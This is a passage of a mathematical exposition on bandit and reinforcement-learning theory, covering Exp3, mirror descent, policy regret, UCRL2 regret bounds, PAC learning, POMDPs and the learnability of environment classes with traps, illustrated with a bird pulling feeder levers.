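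Exp3 can also play a repeated zero-sum game without knowing the payoffs. The value of the game, V, is the most that the learner could guarantee per round on average if it knew the payoffs. The strategy that guarantees V may be a random mixture of moves, but the best single move in hindsight earns at least as much as any mixture. So Exp3 earns at least $TV-\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ on average over T rounds, however many moves the opponent has. The same argument covers robust bandits with finitely many arms. Kosoy compares this kind of guarantee with Game UCB, which keeps a confidence interval for every pair of moves. With ten moves on each side, 10,000 rounds and payoffs in [0,1], Game UCB's regret bound is about 9,700. Kosoy reports that Game UCB still did better than Exp3 in many experiments, and that its inventors had no solid theoretical explanation for this.

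### Online convex optimization

The proof of Exp3 treats losses as arbitrary numbers, and the same approach works for many problems besides bandits. In *online convex optimization*, the learner picks a point $x_t$ in a convex set X in each round, and then sees a convex loss function $f_t$ that an adversary has chosen. Regret compares its total loss with that of the best fixed point. A simple method is *online gradient descent*, which takes a step against the gradient $g_t=\nabla f_t(x_t)$ and then moves to the nearest point of X. Moving to the nearest point never increases the distance to any x in X, so

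$$\|x_{t+1}-x\|^2\le\|x_t-x\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,x_t-x\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

By convexity, $f_t(x_t)-f_t(x)\le\langle g_t,x_t-x\rangle$. If X lies within distance R of the starting point and the gradients have length at most G, summing over the rounds gives regret of at most $R^2/(2\eta)+\eta TG^2/2$. The best learning rate η makes this bound RG√T.

A bandit fits this framework if $x_t$ is the probability distribution $p_t$ over the arms. The expected loss $\sum_i p_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}$ is linear in $p_t$, and its gradient is the list of losses $\ell_t$. If the learner sees the losses of all the arms, the gradient can be as long as √K, and gradient descent has a regret bound of √(KT). The argument for Exp3 also works with the true losses and gives √(2T ln K), because the last sum is at most 1 per round instead of K. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are 3,162 and 372.

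*Mirror descent* explains the difference by letting the learner measure distance in another way. It uses a strictly convex function F and the *Bregman divergence*

$$D_F(x,y)=F(x)-F(y)-\langle\nabla F(y),x-y\rangle,$$

the gap between F(x) and the tangent to F at y. The learner finds the point $w_{t+1}$ with $\nabla F(w_{t+1})=\nabla F(x_t)-\eta g_t$ and moves to the point of X with the smallest divergence from it. Its regret is at most

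$$\frac{D_F(x,x_1)}{\eta}+\frac1\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_F(x_t,w_{t+1}),$$

where x is the best fixed point and $x_1$ is the minimum of F on X. With $F(x)=\frac12\|x\|^2$ the divergence is half the squared distance, and mirror descent is gradient descent.

For the negative entropy, $F(p)=\sum_i(p_i\ln p_i-p_i)$, the gradient has entries $\ln p_i$, so the step gives $\ln w_i=\ln p_i-\eta\ell_i$, or $w_i=p_ie^{-\eta\ell_i}$. The nearest probability distribution to $w$ in this divergence is $w$ divided by its sum, which gives exponential weights. The first divergence in the bound is at most $\ln K$ because the learner starts from the uniform distribution, and each of the others is at most $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_i\ell_i^2$, so the bound is the same as the one from the potential argument.

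A learner that doesn't see all the losses can run the same method on estimates of them. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives Exp3 this way, by running the full-information algorithm Hedge on importance-weighted losses. The entropy matters even more here because its bound multiplies each squared estimate by $p_i$. This cancels one of the two factors of $1/p_i$, so the sum over arms is at most K on average. For gradient descent, the corresponding average can be as large as $\sum_i 1/p_i$, which is unbounded.

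### The hardest prior

In a worst-case bound the learner moves first and nature picks the least favourable environment. In a Bayesian bound nature's move is a prior, and the learner picks the best policy for it. Under some conditions the order makes no difference:

$$\min_\pi\max_\mu\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_\zeta\min_\pi\mathrm{BReg}_T(\pi,\zeta).$$

The left side is always at least as large as the right, because a policy's worst case is at least as bad as its average under any prior. The reverse inequality requires a *minimax theorem*, and three of its conditions matter.

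First, the learner may randomise. Suppose exactly one of two levers gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the bird has a single round. A deterministic bird has a worst-case regret of 1, but its average regret under the hardest prior, fifty-fifty, is ½. If the bird chooses by a fair coin flip, its worst-case expected regret is also ½.

The other two are that the set of environments is compact and that each policy's regret varies continuously across it. To see what goes wrong without them, suppose there are infinitely many levers, and in environment n, lever n and all later levers always pay 1 while the earlier ones pay nothing. Under any prior, the bird can bring its Bayesian regret as close to zero as it likes by choosing a lever so far along that it almost certainly pays. But for any rule the bird commits to, some n is so large that the rule almost never reaches a paying lever in T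 rounds, so the worst-case regret is T. Adding an environment in which no lever pays makes the set compact, but this doesn't help because regret isn't continuous there. It is zero in that environment and nearly T in its neighbours.

The theorem gives a second way to bound regret in adversarial bandits. Let an environment be a complete table of rewards, each 0 or 1, for K arms and T rounds. There are finitely many tables, so the equality holds. The information-ratio bound from the last section also holds for any prior over tables, with A* as the best arm in hindsight, because its proof doesn't assume that the means are fixed. So for ten arms and 10,000 rounds, some policy has regret of at most 339 on every table, which is half of Exp3's bound. The argument doesn't identify that policy. Bongole and colleagues report that Lattimore and Szepesvári used this approach in 2019 for partial monitoring,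 a broad family of problems that includes adversarial bandits.

For Markov decision processes, Buening and colleagues proved the equality in 2023, assuming finitely many states and actions and a known reward function. Bongole and colleagues extend it to continuous states and actions under the conditions above, with a finite horizon and bounded regret. Their bound, built from runs of Thompson sampling, sums over the time steps a measure of how much the states and outcomes under the optimal policy differ from those the learner expects. They derive explicit rates in T only for three kinds of bandit: √(KT ln K) for K arms, D√(T ln T) for linear bandits in D dimensions, and √(KT ln N) for N possible *contextual* bandits, in which the learner sees a state each round but can't influence the next one. When actions change the state, the paper reduces the worst case to a Bayesian problem but doesn't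 solve that problem.

### Adversaries that react

Exp3's bound holds even if the adversary's rewards depend on the learner's earlier pulls. In that case, regret compares the learner's total reward with the sum of what arm i would have given in each round after the learner's actual past, not with what the learner would have earned by pulling arm i from the start. Kosoy calls low regret in this sense a "modest" goal, since it only rules out that switching to some fixed arm for a single round would have been consistently better.

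Low regret against the best fixed lever is sometimes worth having. In the earlier example, each of the three levers is certain to give seeds unless it was the last one visited, in which case it gives them half the time. In every round after the first, the three chances add up to 2.5, so the best fixed lever in hindsight has an average chance of at least 0.83 per round. Over 1,000 rounds Exp3's regret is at most 81, so it collects at least 752 seeds on average. A bird that stays on one lever gets about 500, and one that keeps switching gets 1,000.

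In other cases, low regret is worthless. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can achieve it by finding an arm that provokes the adversary into making every arm bad. They define *policy regret*, which compares the learner with what a fixed arm would really have earned:

$$\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(i,\dots,i)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

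Here $g_t$ is the reward as a function of all pulls up to round t. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Suppose every lever gives seeds in every round, unless the bird steps on lever 1 first, in which case no lever gives seeds after that. This is a trap in the sense of the first section. If the bird starts on lever 1 with probability p, its policy regret is p(T − 1). Its ordinary regret is zero, because in each round all the levers are equally good. The adversary can set the trap on whichever lever the bird is most likely to start on, so p is at least 1/K.

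Arora and colleagues show that sublinear policy regret is possible against adversaries that remember only the learner's last m pulls. The learner plays the same arm throughout each block of τ rounds and gives Exp3 the block's average loss as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only pulls of the current arm, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played that arm. The policy regret is then at most $\sqrt{2\tau TK\ln K}+Tm/\tau+\tau$, which is of order $T^{2/3}$ if τ is of order $T^{1/3}$. For three arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of 53 rounds give a bound of about 37,600.

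The levers with a memory fit this case, but playing in blocks does harm there. A bird that stays on the same lever for 53 rounds gets seeds just over half the time, while plain Exp3 gets them at least 83% of the time. Policy regret compares the bird only with birds that never switch, and those do badly here. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. These levers are a counterexample, because a bird that never leaves lever 1 has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of half a seed per round. Neither measure compares the bird with one that alternates levers, which is the best policy.

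### When the adversary controls the transitions

In an environment with states, the adversary can pick a new Markov decision process for every episode, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy. Running Exp3 with policies as arms gives a useless bound, because even small problems have far too many policies. Changing the algorithm would not fully remove the difficulty.

Suppose that opening a feeder takes six steps, each with ten options, and only one sequence of options works. After each of the first five steps the bird enters one of two rooms, one of which means that all its choices so far were right. If the rooms keep their meaning from one episode to the next, the bird can find the sequence one step at a time, in at most about 60 episodes. Now suppose that before every episode the adversary flips coins to decide which room means what at each step. Each episode is still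 an ordinary decision process with a dozen or so states, but the bird can no longer learn anything from which room it is in. The best fixed policy opens the feeder in every episode, while the bird has to try the million sequences one by one, which takes about 500,000 episodes on average. With twice as many steps, there would be a million times as many sequences.

Foster and colleagues give a general explanation for this. An adversary can draw a model at random in each round, which to the learner is the same as facing one fixed mixture of models, so the learner has to cope with every mixture of the models in its class. A mixture of ordinary bandits is again an ordinary bandit, so the problem gets no harder. But a mixture of Markov decision processes is usually not a Markov decision process, because earlier events in an episode give information about which process the adversary drew. For this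 case they derive a lower bound on regret that grows exponentially with the number of states or the number of steps per episode, whichever is smaller, which agrees with earlier results by Liu, Wang and Jin. The problem is easier if the transitions are fixed and known to the learner and the adversary controls only the rewards.

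## UCRL2 and learning in environments with states

In a bandit, pulling a bad arm lowers the reward only in that round. In an environment with states, a bad action can also move the learner to a worse state and lower its rewards for many later steps, so a regret bound has to account for how long recovery takes.

### The lever that scares the bird

In a Markov decision process, the setting of posterior sampling, each state s and action a has a mean reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 and a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to each state s′. There are S states and A actions, and the learner doesn't know p or r. Here the process never resets to a starting state, so the learner acts in one continuous run.

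Suppose the bird is at a feeder with two levers. Lever 1 gives a portion of seeds with probability 0.8. Lever 2 always gives a portion, but its noise scares the bird into a tree, where there is nothing to eat. Whatever the bird does in the tree, it returns to the feeder with probability 0.1 per step, which takes 10 steps on average. Lever 2 has the higher immediate reward, but always pulling it gives one portion every 11 steps on average, or about 0.09 per step, while always pulling lever 1 gives 0.8.

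The benchmark is the best long-run average reward ρ*, here 0.8, and regret is $T\rho^*-\sum_t r_t$. To price a single action, we also need the *bias* h*(s), the total advantage, under the optimal policy, of starting in state s. A bird that starts in the tree misses 0.8 seeds per step for 10 steps on average, so h* is 8 at the feeder if we set it to 0 in the tree. The cost of action a in state s is then

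$$\Delta(s,a)=\rho^*+h^*(s)-r(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h^*(s').$$

For lever 2 this is 0.8 + 8 − 1 − 0 = 7.8 seeds. These values play the same role as the gaps in a bandit. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) states that expected regret is the expected sum of these values over all actions taken, plus the difference in bias between the first state and the last.

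### Diameter, bias span and mixing time

Three quantities measure how long mistakes last. The *diameter* is

$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\min_\pi\mathbb E_\pi[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s'],$$

and it ignores rewards completely. The *bias span* is the largest value of h* minus the smallest. It can't exceed D, because from the worst state the learner can travel to the best one in at most D steps on average and miss at most 1 per step on the way. The *mixing time* of the optimal policy, in the version that the early algorithms E3 and R-max use, is the number of steps until its average reward is within ε of ρ* from any starting state.

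The bird's tree shows how far these can differ. In a second version of the example, the tree has berries worth 0.75 per step.

| | Empty tree | Tree with berries |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 10 | 10 |
| Bias span | 8 | 0.5 |
| Mixing time, ε = 0.1 | 80 | 1 |
| Mixing time, ε = 0.01 | 800 | 50 |

The berries make a trip to the tree nearly harmless, which the other two quantities reflect but the diameter does not. A drawback of the mixing time is that it grows as ε shrinks. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can be about D/ε. Other papers use the slowest mixing time over all policies and assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. The bird's world violates this assumption, because a bird that only pulls lever 1 never goes back to the tree.

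A process is called *communicating* if the learner can get from every state to every other, and its diameter is then finite. A *weakly communicating* process may also have states that the learner leaves for good under every policy, such as a nest that the bird can't re-enter after leaving. Such states make the diameter infinite, but the bias span is still finite.

Without resets, no useful regret bound can depend on S, A and T alone. Suppose the bird doesn't know which of the two levers is the loud one. It has no data before its first pull, so in one of the two possible environments it pulls the loud lever first with probability at least ½. Let the chance of leaving the tree be 1/T per step. For T = 1,000, a bird in the tree spends about 632 of the remaining steps there and loses about 506 seeds, so its expected regret in that environment is at least about 250. By the same argument, the expected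 regret is at least about T/4 for every large T, even with only two states and two actions. The diameter in this example is T. If we hold the diameter fixed as T grows, the loss from the first pull stops growing with T. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses the extreme case, an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 forever and another state that gives no reward, to motivate weak communication as a sufficient condition for learnability.

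### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues, applies UCB's optimism to whole models. Its inputs are S, A and the allowed failure probability δ, but not D. It runs in episodes of varying length and performs three steps at the start of each episode, at time t.

First, it estimates the mean reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $\hat p(\cdot|s,a)$ from its N(s,a) earlier tries of each action in each state. A model is *plausible* if it satisfies, for every s and a,

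$$|\tilde r-\hat r|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}},\qquad \|\tilde p-\hat p\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all next states.

Second, it looks for the plausible model with the highest achievable average reward and a policy that is nearly optimal in it. This sounds like a search over infinitely many models, but the learner can treat the choice of transition probabilities as part of the action and run ordinary value iteration:

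$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_a\Big\{\tilde r(s,a)+\max_{\tilde p}\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum is easy to compute. If the allowed distance is d, the learner adds d/2 to the probability of the state with the highest value and takes the same amount away from the states with the lowest. (A robust model also allows a set of distributions for each state and action, but there nature picks the worst one, so the inner maximum becomes a minimum.)

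Third, UCRL2 uses that policy until it has tried some action in some state as many times during the episode as before it. This doubling rule limits the number of episodes to $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$, which is about 1,360 for S = 10, A = 5 and a billion steps. Optimistic algorithms usually use this rule to decide when to update their policy, and Thompson sampling without resets also needs a way to decide how long to keep each sampled model.

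At t = 1,000 with δ = 0.05, the allowed distance for transitions is at least 2 until the bird has pulled lever 2 about 79 times. Two distributions can't differ by more than 2, so up to that point there are plausible models in which the noise never moves the bird. Lever 2 then looks at least as good as lever 1, although each pull loses the bird 7.8 seeds.

### The regret proof and its martingale step

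While the true model is plausible, the optimistic average reward $\tilde\rho$ is at least ρ*, up to a small numerical error. It is enough, then, to bound how far $\tilde\rho$ exceeds what the learner earns. Let w(s) be the value of state s in the optimistic model, shifted so that the values are centred on zero. When value iteration has converged, the optimistic model satisfies, nearly exactly, $\tilde\rho-\tilde r(s)=\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s)w(s')-w(s)$. Apart from errors in the estimated rewards, the regret of the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is therefore at most

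$$\sum_{s'}(\tilde p-p)(s')\,w(s')\;+\;\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')\,w(s')-w(s_{t+1})\Big]\;+\;\Big[w(s_{t+1})-w(s_t)\Big].$$

The diameter D enters the regret bound because the values w of any two states differ by at most D. The plausible set contains the true transitions, so in the optimistic model the learner can also travel from any state to any other within D steps on average. If one state's value exceeded another's by more than D, the learner could start from the lower-valued state, travel to the higher-valued one and lose less than the difference.

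The first term is the model error. Both $\tilde p$ and $p$ lie within the allowed distance of $\hat p$, and $w$ lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$, so the term is at most $D\sqrt{14S\ln(2AT/\delta)/N}$. Since the counts at most double within an episode, the sum of $1/\sqrt N$ over the whole run is at most $(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{SAT}$.

The middle bracket is the martingale step, which compares the state the learner moved to, $s_{t+1}$, with the average over all possible next states. Given the past, the difference has mean zero and is at most D in size, so the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits the sum to about $D\sqrt{2.5\,T\ln(8T/\delta)}$. The terms of the last bracket cancel from one step to the next within an episode and leave at most D per episode, which is why the learner must not change its policy too often.

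Altogether, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le34\,D\,S\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The bound has content only if its right-hand side is below T. Squaring and rearranging gives

$$T>34^2D^2S^2A\ln(T/\delta).$$

For S = 10, A = 5 and D = 20, the factor before the logarithm is 1,156 × 200,000, or about 231 million. With δ = 0.05, the two sides are equal at T ≈ 5.9 billion, where the logarithm is about 25.5. For a regret of 0.1 per step, the same calculation gives about 700 billion steps.

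Part of this is rounding, because Jaksch and colleagues combine all the terms into the constant 34 to get a short formula. The model error has a constant of $(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{14}$, about 9, and the other terms are small by comparison. If we add up the proof's terms separately, the bound drops below $T$ after about 430 million steps, which is 14 times sooner but still a very long time for ten states.

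The bound proves that the class of all communicating processes with S states and A actions is learnable, because the regret per step goes to zero for each fixed diameter D. However, no single rate holds for the whole class. The two-lever argument with a diameter of T shows that no algorithm can keep the worst-case regret over the class below a constant times $T^p$ for any p < 1, so the class fails Appel and Kosoy's stronger definition unless D has an upper limit.

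If the environment changes ℓ − 1 times and its diameter never exceeds D, restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule keeps the regret against the best policy for each period between changes below $65\,\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt{A\ln(T/\delta)}$. This is consistent with the hardness of adversarial transitions, since an adversary that redraws the model every few steps makes ℓ proportional to T, and the bound is then no longer sublinear in T.

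### The lower bound and what later work sharpened

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is an environment where its regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, if S and A are at least 10, D ≥ 20 log S/log A and T ≥ DSA. The core of the hard environment has two states, with rewards 0 and 1. Every action moves the learner between them with probability 4/D, except one good action that leaves the zero-reward state slightly more often. The learner can detect a gap in average reward only through these rare transitions, so each step gives about 1/D as much evidence as in a bandit with the same gap, which is why D appears under the root.

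For S = A = 10, D = 20 and 100 billion steps, the lower bound on regret is about 212,000 and the upper bound is about 36 billion. The upper bound is about 170,000 times larger, which is the product of a factor of about 2,270 from the constants, about 14 from the $\sqrt{DS}$ missing from the lower bound, and about 5 from the logarithm.

Later work removed the excess factor of $\sqrt{DS}$. The excess $\sqrt S$ comes from guarding against errors in the transition probabilities for every possible w at once. In the slides *Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Lattimore shows how to avoid this in the episodic case. For one fixed value function v, the error $\sum_{s'}(\hat p-p)(s')v(s')$ is an average of independent terms, so its confidence width has no factor of $\sqrt S$. Later work also replaced D with the bias span, written H. The resulting rate, $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithms, is the best possible.

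Zhang and Ji reached this rate in 2019 with an intractable algorithm that has to know H. Boone and Zhang gave the first tractable algorithm that reaches it without knowing H, but only once T exceeds $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$, according to Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. For S = 10, A = 5 and H = 20, that is about $10^{67}$ steps. Zamir and colleagues reduce the threshold to $H^2S^3A$, or 2 million steps, and to $HS^3A$, or 100,000, if the learner knows H. These thresholds leave out constants and logarithms, so they can't be compared with the 5.9 billion. When the transitions are deterministic, the regret of their algorithm hardly grows with T.

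Zamir and colleagues prove that without prior knowledge of H, no algorithm can reduce the extra terms in the bound below order $H^2SA$. The learner cannot avoid this by estimating H first. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough for a tight upper bound on H. The proof uses pairs of environments whose best average rewards are ½ and ½ + ε. However small ε is, the two environments have different optimal policies, with different bias spans.

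UCRL2 itself fails in weakly communicating environments. If the bird can't re-enter a nest, UCRL2's optimistic model still gives that nest the maximum reward and gives some action a tiny probability of leading there, so the algorithm never settles on the best policy.

### PAC guarantees

An older kind of guarantee bounds the number of mistakes a learner makes, but not the total reward it loses from them. A learner is *(ε, δ)-PAC* ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is worse than optimal by more than ε in at most N(ε, δ) steps or episodes, however long it runs. Usually N must be polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and a horizon or mixing time.

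Kearns and Singh's E3 and Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max were the first well-known examples. R-max keeps a model in which any action tried fewer than m times in a state leads to the maximum reward forever. After m tries, it switches to the observed frequencies and then keeps them fixed. A learner that acts optimally in this model either does nearly as well as the optimal policy or soon tries an action that still needs data. Each of the SA state-action pairs needs only m tries, so the number of bad steps is limited.

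A PAC bound for one ε does not guarantee low regret. If two levers give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, a learner that always pulls the second satisfies the PAC definition for ε = 0.1 with no mistakes, but its regret is 0.05T. Low regret does not guarantee a PAC bound either. If a learner whose regret grows like √T is made to pull a lever 0.3 worse than the best one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its regret rises by at most 0.3√T, but it makes infinitely many mistakes larger than 0.1, so no N(ε,δ) exists for ε = 0.1. UCRL2 is a less artificial example. For a given ε, the proven limit on the number of steps it spends in episodes with average regret above ε is $34^2D^2S^2A\ln(T/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which grows without bound as T does.

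If the learner knows T, it can choose ε to minimize its regret bound. With N = C/ε², the regret is at most C/ε² + εT. This bound is smallest when ε is of order $(C/T)^{1/3}$, and is then of order $T^{2/3}$. This is worse than √T because the learner aims for the same accuracy ε in all T steps.

*Uniform-PAC* learning, which Dann and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes the need to choose. One algorithm must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit N(ε,δ) for all ε at the same time. Write $N_\varepsilon$ for the number of mistakes larger than ε. A mistake of size x counts towards $N_\varepsilon$ for every ε below x, so the total regret over T episodes is the integral of $N_\varepsilon$ over ε. With $N_\varepsilon\le C/\varepsilon^2$ and mistakes of size at most 1,

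$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\int_0^1N_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon\le\int_0^1\min\Big(T,\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)d\varepsilon\le2\sqrt{CT}.$$

The √T rate comes back, and since the number of mistakes of every size is finite, the learner's policy also converges to the optimum.

In environments without resets, PAC bounds can miss the loss from a mistake that can't be undone, because they usually compare the learner with the optimal policy from the learner's *current* state. The same is true of *γ-regret*, $\sum_t\big((1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s_t)-r_t\big)$, where $V^*_\gamma(s)$ is the highest possible discounted total reward from state s. Suppose the bird can never leave the tree. If it pulls lever 2 first, its γ-regret in that step is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The best possible reward in the tree is 0, so it adds no γ-regret from then on. Its total is −0.2, although it loses 0.8 seeds per step forever. This is why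 algorithms can have low γ-regret with no condition on the diameter. The discounted regret in the definition of learnability compares the learner with the optimal policy from the first step, and here it is near 0.8. A reader of a discounted theorem should check which of the two it uses. Zamir and colleagues show that in weakly communicating environments the two differ by at most $(1-\gamma)T$ times the span of $V^*_\gamma$, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other.

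### Hidden states

In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) the learner sees only an observation whose distribution depends on the hidden state. With the three levers, the last one visited gives seeds only half the time and the other two always do. This is a POMDP with three hidden states, one for each possible last lever. If the learner doesn't know what the states are, it can't use UCRL2's counts. It could treat its whole history as the state, but then it would never visit the same state twice.

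Learning can also be extremely slow. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* cites a result that finding a good policy can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon. This happens in the feeder with six steps and ten options at each, if the rooms give no clue whether the bird's choices were right and the feeder starts again after every sixth step. The bird then has to try up to a million sequences, even though about a dozen hidden states describe its world.

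Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, obtain near-optimal average reward in every *connected* POMDP. Their main tool is an approximate reset, a strategy that leaves the learner in roughly the same distribution over hidden states wherever it began. They prove that such a strategy always exists. One of their algorithms converges in time that is exponential in a horizon of the optimal policy but doesn't depend on the number of hidden states.

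A simple version of the idea proves that the finite-state communicating POMDPs with given actions and observations form a learnable class. The learner first acts at random for a number of steps drawn uniformly between 1 and L. Because it can reach every hidden state from every other, the distribution of the final state approaches one that does not depend on the starting state, with an error of order 1/L. The random length matters if the states follow a periodic pattern. After each such walk, the learner tries a policy for h steps. There are finitely many h-step policies and the trials are nearly independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the learner can treat the policies as the arms of a bandit. It then alternates between random walks and the best policy it has found. If h and L grow slowly enough with the horizon, and L stays small compared with h, the regret per step goes to zero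 in every POMDP of the class.

For the levers with a memory, a single random pull is a perfect reset. A bird that makes one random pull and then alternates between two levers for four steps has a 1/3 chance of repeating the previous lever on the random pull, and again on the pull after it. A repeat loses half a portion on average, so the bird loses 1/3 of a portion over the five steps, or 0.067 per step, and longer runs reduce the loss per step further. The same trials with random actions can test all 14 million possible four-step policies, because each trial agrees with any given policy with probability 1/81. The number of trials needed therefore grows like $A^h$, whereas testing each policy separately would take far too many.

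One step in the argument depends on the learner seeing its rewards. An agent that knows its starting state might do better forever than one that begins after a random walk. If rewards are visible, the second agent can guess its state, play accordingly, and do another walk whenever the rewards fall short, so it does as well in the long run. But suppose a hidden state flips between 0 and 1 at every step, and the learner earns 1 whenever it names the state correctly but never sees a reward or any other clue. The best policy for each starting state earns 1 per step, while a learner that doesn't know the starting state earns ½ on average over the two. The class with both starting states therefore isn't learnable, even though the POMDP is communicating. The infra-Bayesian definitions exclude this case because they make the reward a known function of the action and the observation. *Sublinear Regret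 for Learning POMDPs* (2021) treats rewards as usually unobserved, but assumes that the learner knows how they depend on the hidden state.

Faster rates require the learner to know more in advance. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs*, assume that the learner knows how observations depend on states and has to learn only the transitions. Their version of posterior sampling has regret of order ln T with finitely many candidate models, and of order $T^{2/3}$ in the general case under two further technical assumptions. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) improves the general rate to √T.

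Claim (d) is that finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs are learnable. If every credal set has one member, it reduces to the statement about ordinary POMDPs that the random-walk argument proves. With larger credal sets that argument fails, because nature can steer each walk to a different hidden state. The trials then no longer start from a common distribution, so an average over past trials of a policy gives no guarantee about the next one.

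## Which classes of environments can be learned at all

In a communicating environment, the learner can recover from any mistake. Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* has an example at the opposite extreme, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* works through. An agent goes left or right in the first round, and that choice alone determines its reward in every round. In the environment HeavenHell, going left gives a reward of 1 per round forever, and going right gives 0 forever. In HeavenHell Opp, these rewards are swapped.

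Suppose a policy goes left in the first round with probability p. Its regret is 1 − p in HeavenHell and p in HeavenHell Opp, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\text{HeavenHell})+\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\text{HeavenHell Opp})=1 .$$

Every policy therefore has regret of at least ½ in one of the two environments, and a fair coin flip has exactly ½ in both. This bound doesn't depend on the discount factor, so patience doesn't help, and no family of policies learns the pair. After one round the agent knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge. A Bayesian agent that gives HeavenHell weight 0.4 and HeavenHell Opp weight 0.6 goes right. Its Bayesian regret is 0.4, the lowest possible, but its regret in HeavenHell is 1.

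An action is a *trap* if taking it lowers the expected total reward by an amount that doesn't go to zero as γ tends to 1, even if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. The lever that scares the bird into a tree is not a trap if the bird leaves the tree with probability 0.1 per step. Each trip to the tree then lowers the expected total reward by about 0.008 at γ = 0.999, and this loss goes to zero as γ tends to 1. If the bird can never leave, the loss stays near 0.8.

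A class can be learnable even if one of its environments contains a trap. HeavenHell by itself is learnable, because the policy "go left" has no regret. The problem arises when no first move is safe in every environment of the class. Suppose there are three levers, and in environment i the first pull of lever i leads to hell while the other two lead to heaven. Any two of these environments form a learnable class, since the third lever is safe in both. All three together are not learnable, because any policy's regrets in the three environments add up to 1, so at least one of them is ⅓ or more. Matolcsi says that how an agent should act when there may be traps is a big open question in both ordinary and infra-Bayesian learning theory, and points out that the real world is full of traps, most notably death.

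### Finite subsets are enough

If every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, then the whole class is learnable. The proof uses a diagonal choice in which, as γ grows, the learner switches to policies that handle more and more environments.

Number the environments μ₁, μ₂, … and let $\pi^n_\gamma$ be a family of policies that learns the first n of them. For each γ, let n(γ) be the largest n, up to 1/(1 − γ), for which

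$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^n_\gamma,\mu_i)\le\frac1n\qquad\text{for every } i\le n .$$

Regret is never above 1, so n = 1 always qualifies. For every N, the regrets of $\pi^N_\gamma$ in the first N environments all go to zero as γ goes to 1. There are only N of them, so once γ is close enough to 1 they are all below 1/N, and from then on n(γ) is at least N. Therefore n(γ) grows without limit. The new family plays $\pi^{n(\gamma)}_\gamma$, and its regret in $\mu_i$ is at most 1/n(γ) whenever n(γ) ≥ i.

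By the theorem, every unlearnable countable class has a finite subset that is also unlearnable. That subset has two members for HeavenHell and its opposite, and three for the three levers.

The proof gives no rate that covers the whole class, and sometimes no such rate exists. One example is the two levers, where one lever scares the bird into a tree and the bird may stay there arbitrarily long.

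To see why the class has to be countable, suppose there are two levers and exactly one of them gives seeds in each round, according to an infinite schedule that the bird can't change. Each schedule is one environment. Any finite set of n schedules is learnable, because the bird can always pull the lever that gives seeds under most of the schedules that still fit the past. Each mistake then rules out at least half of the remaining schedules, so the bird makes at most log₂ n mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 1 − γ to the regret, so the regret is at most (1 − γ) log₂ n.

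The class of all schedules is not learnable. If coin flips decide the schedule, the bird gets seeds half the time whatever it does, so its regret averaged over the flips is ½ at every γ. If some family learned the class, its regret would go to zero for every schedule. By the *dominated convergence theorem*, if functions stay below a fixed bound and go to zero at every point, their averages also go to zero. Regret is at most 1, so its average would go to zero, which contradicts the average of ½.

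Matolcsi offers a rule of thumb that a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes loses much reward in any of its environments. The rule can fail for uncountable classes. In the schedule example, a mistake affects only one round, yet the class is not learnable. The class of schedules that a computer program can print is countable, because there are only countably many programs, so it is learnable by the theorem. (The learner constructed in the proof need not be computable.) Some uncountable classes are also learnable, such as the class of all bandits with K arms, which UCB learns.

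### From average regret to regret in each environment

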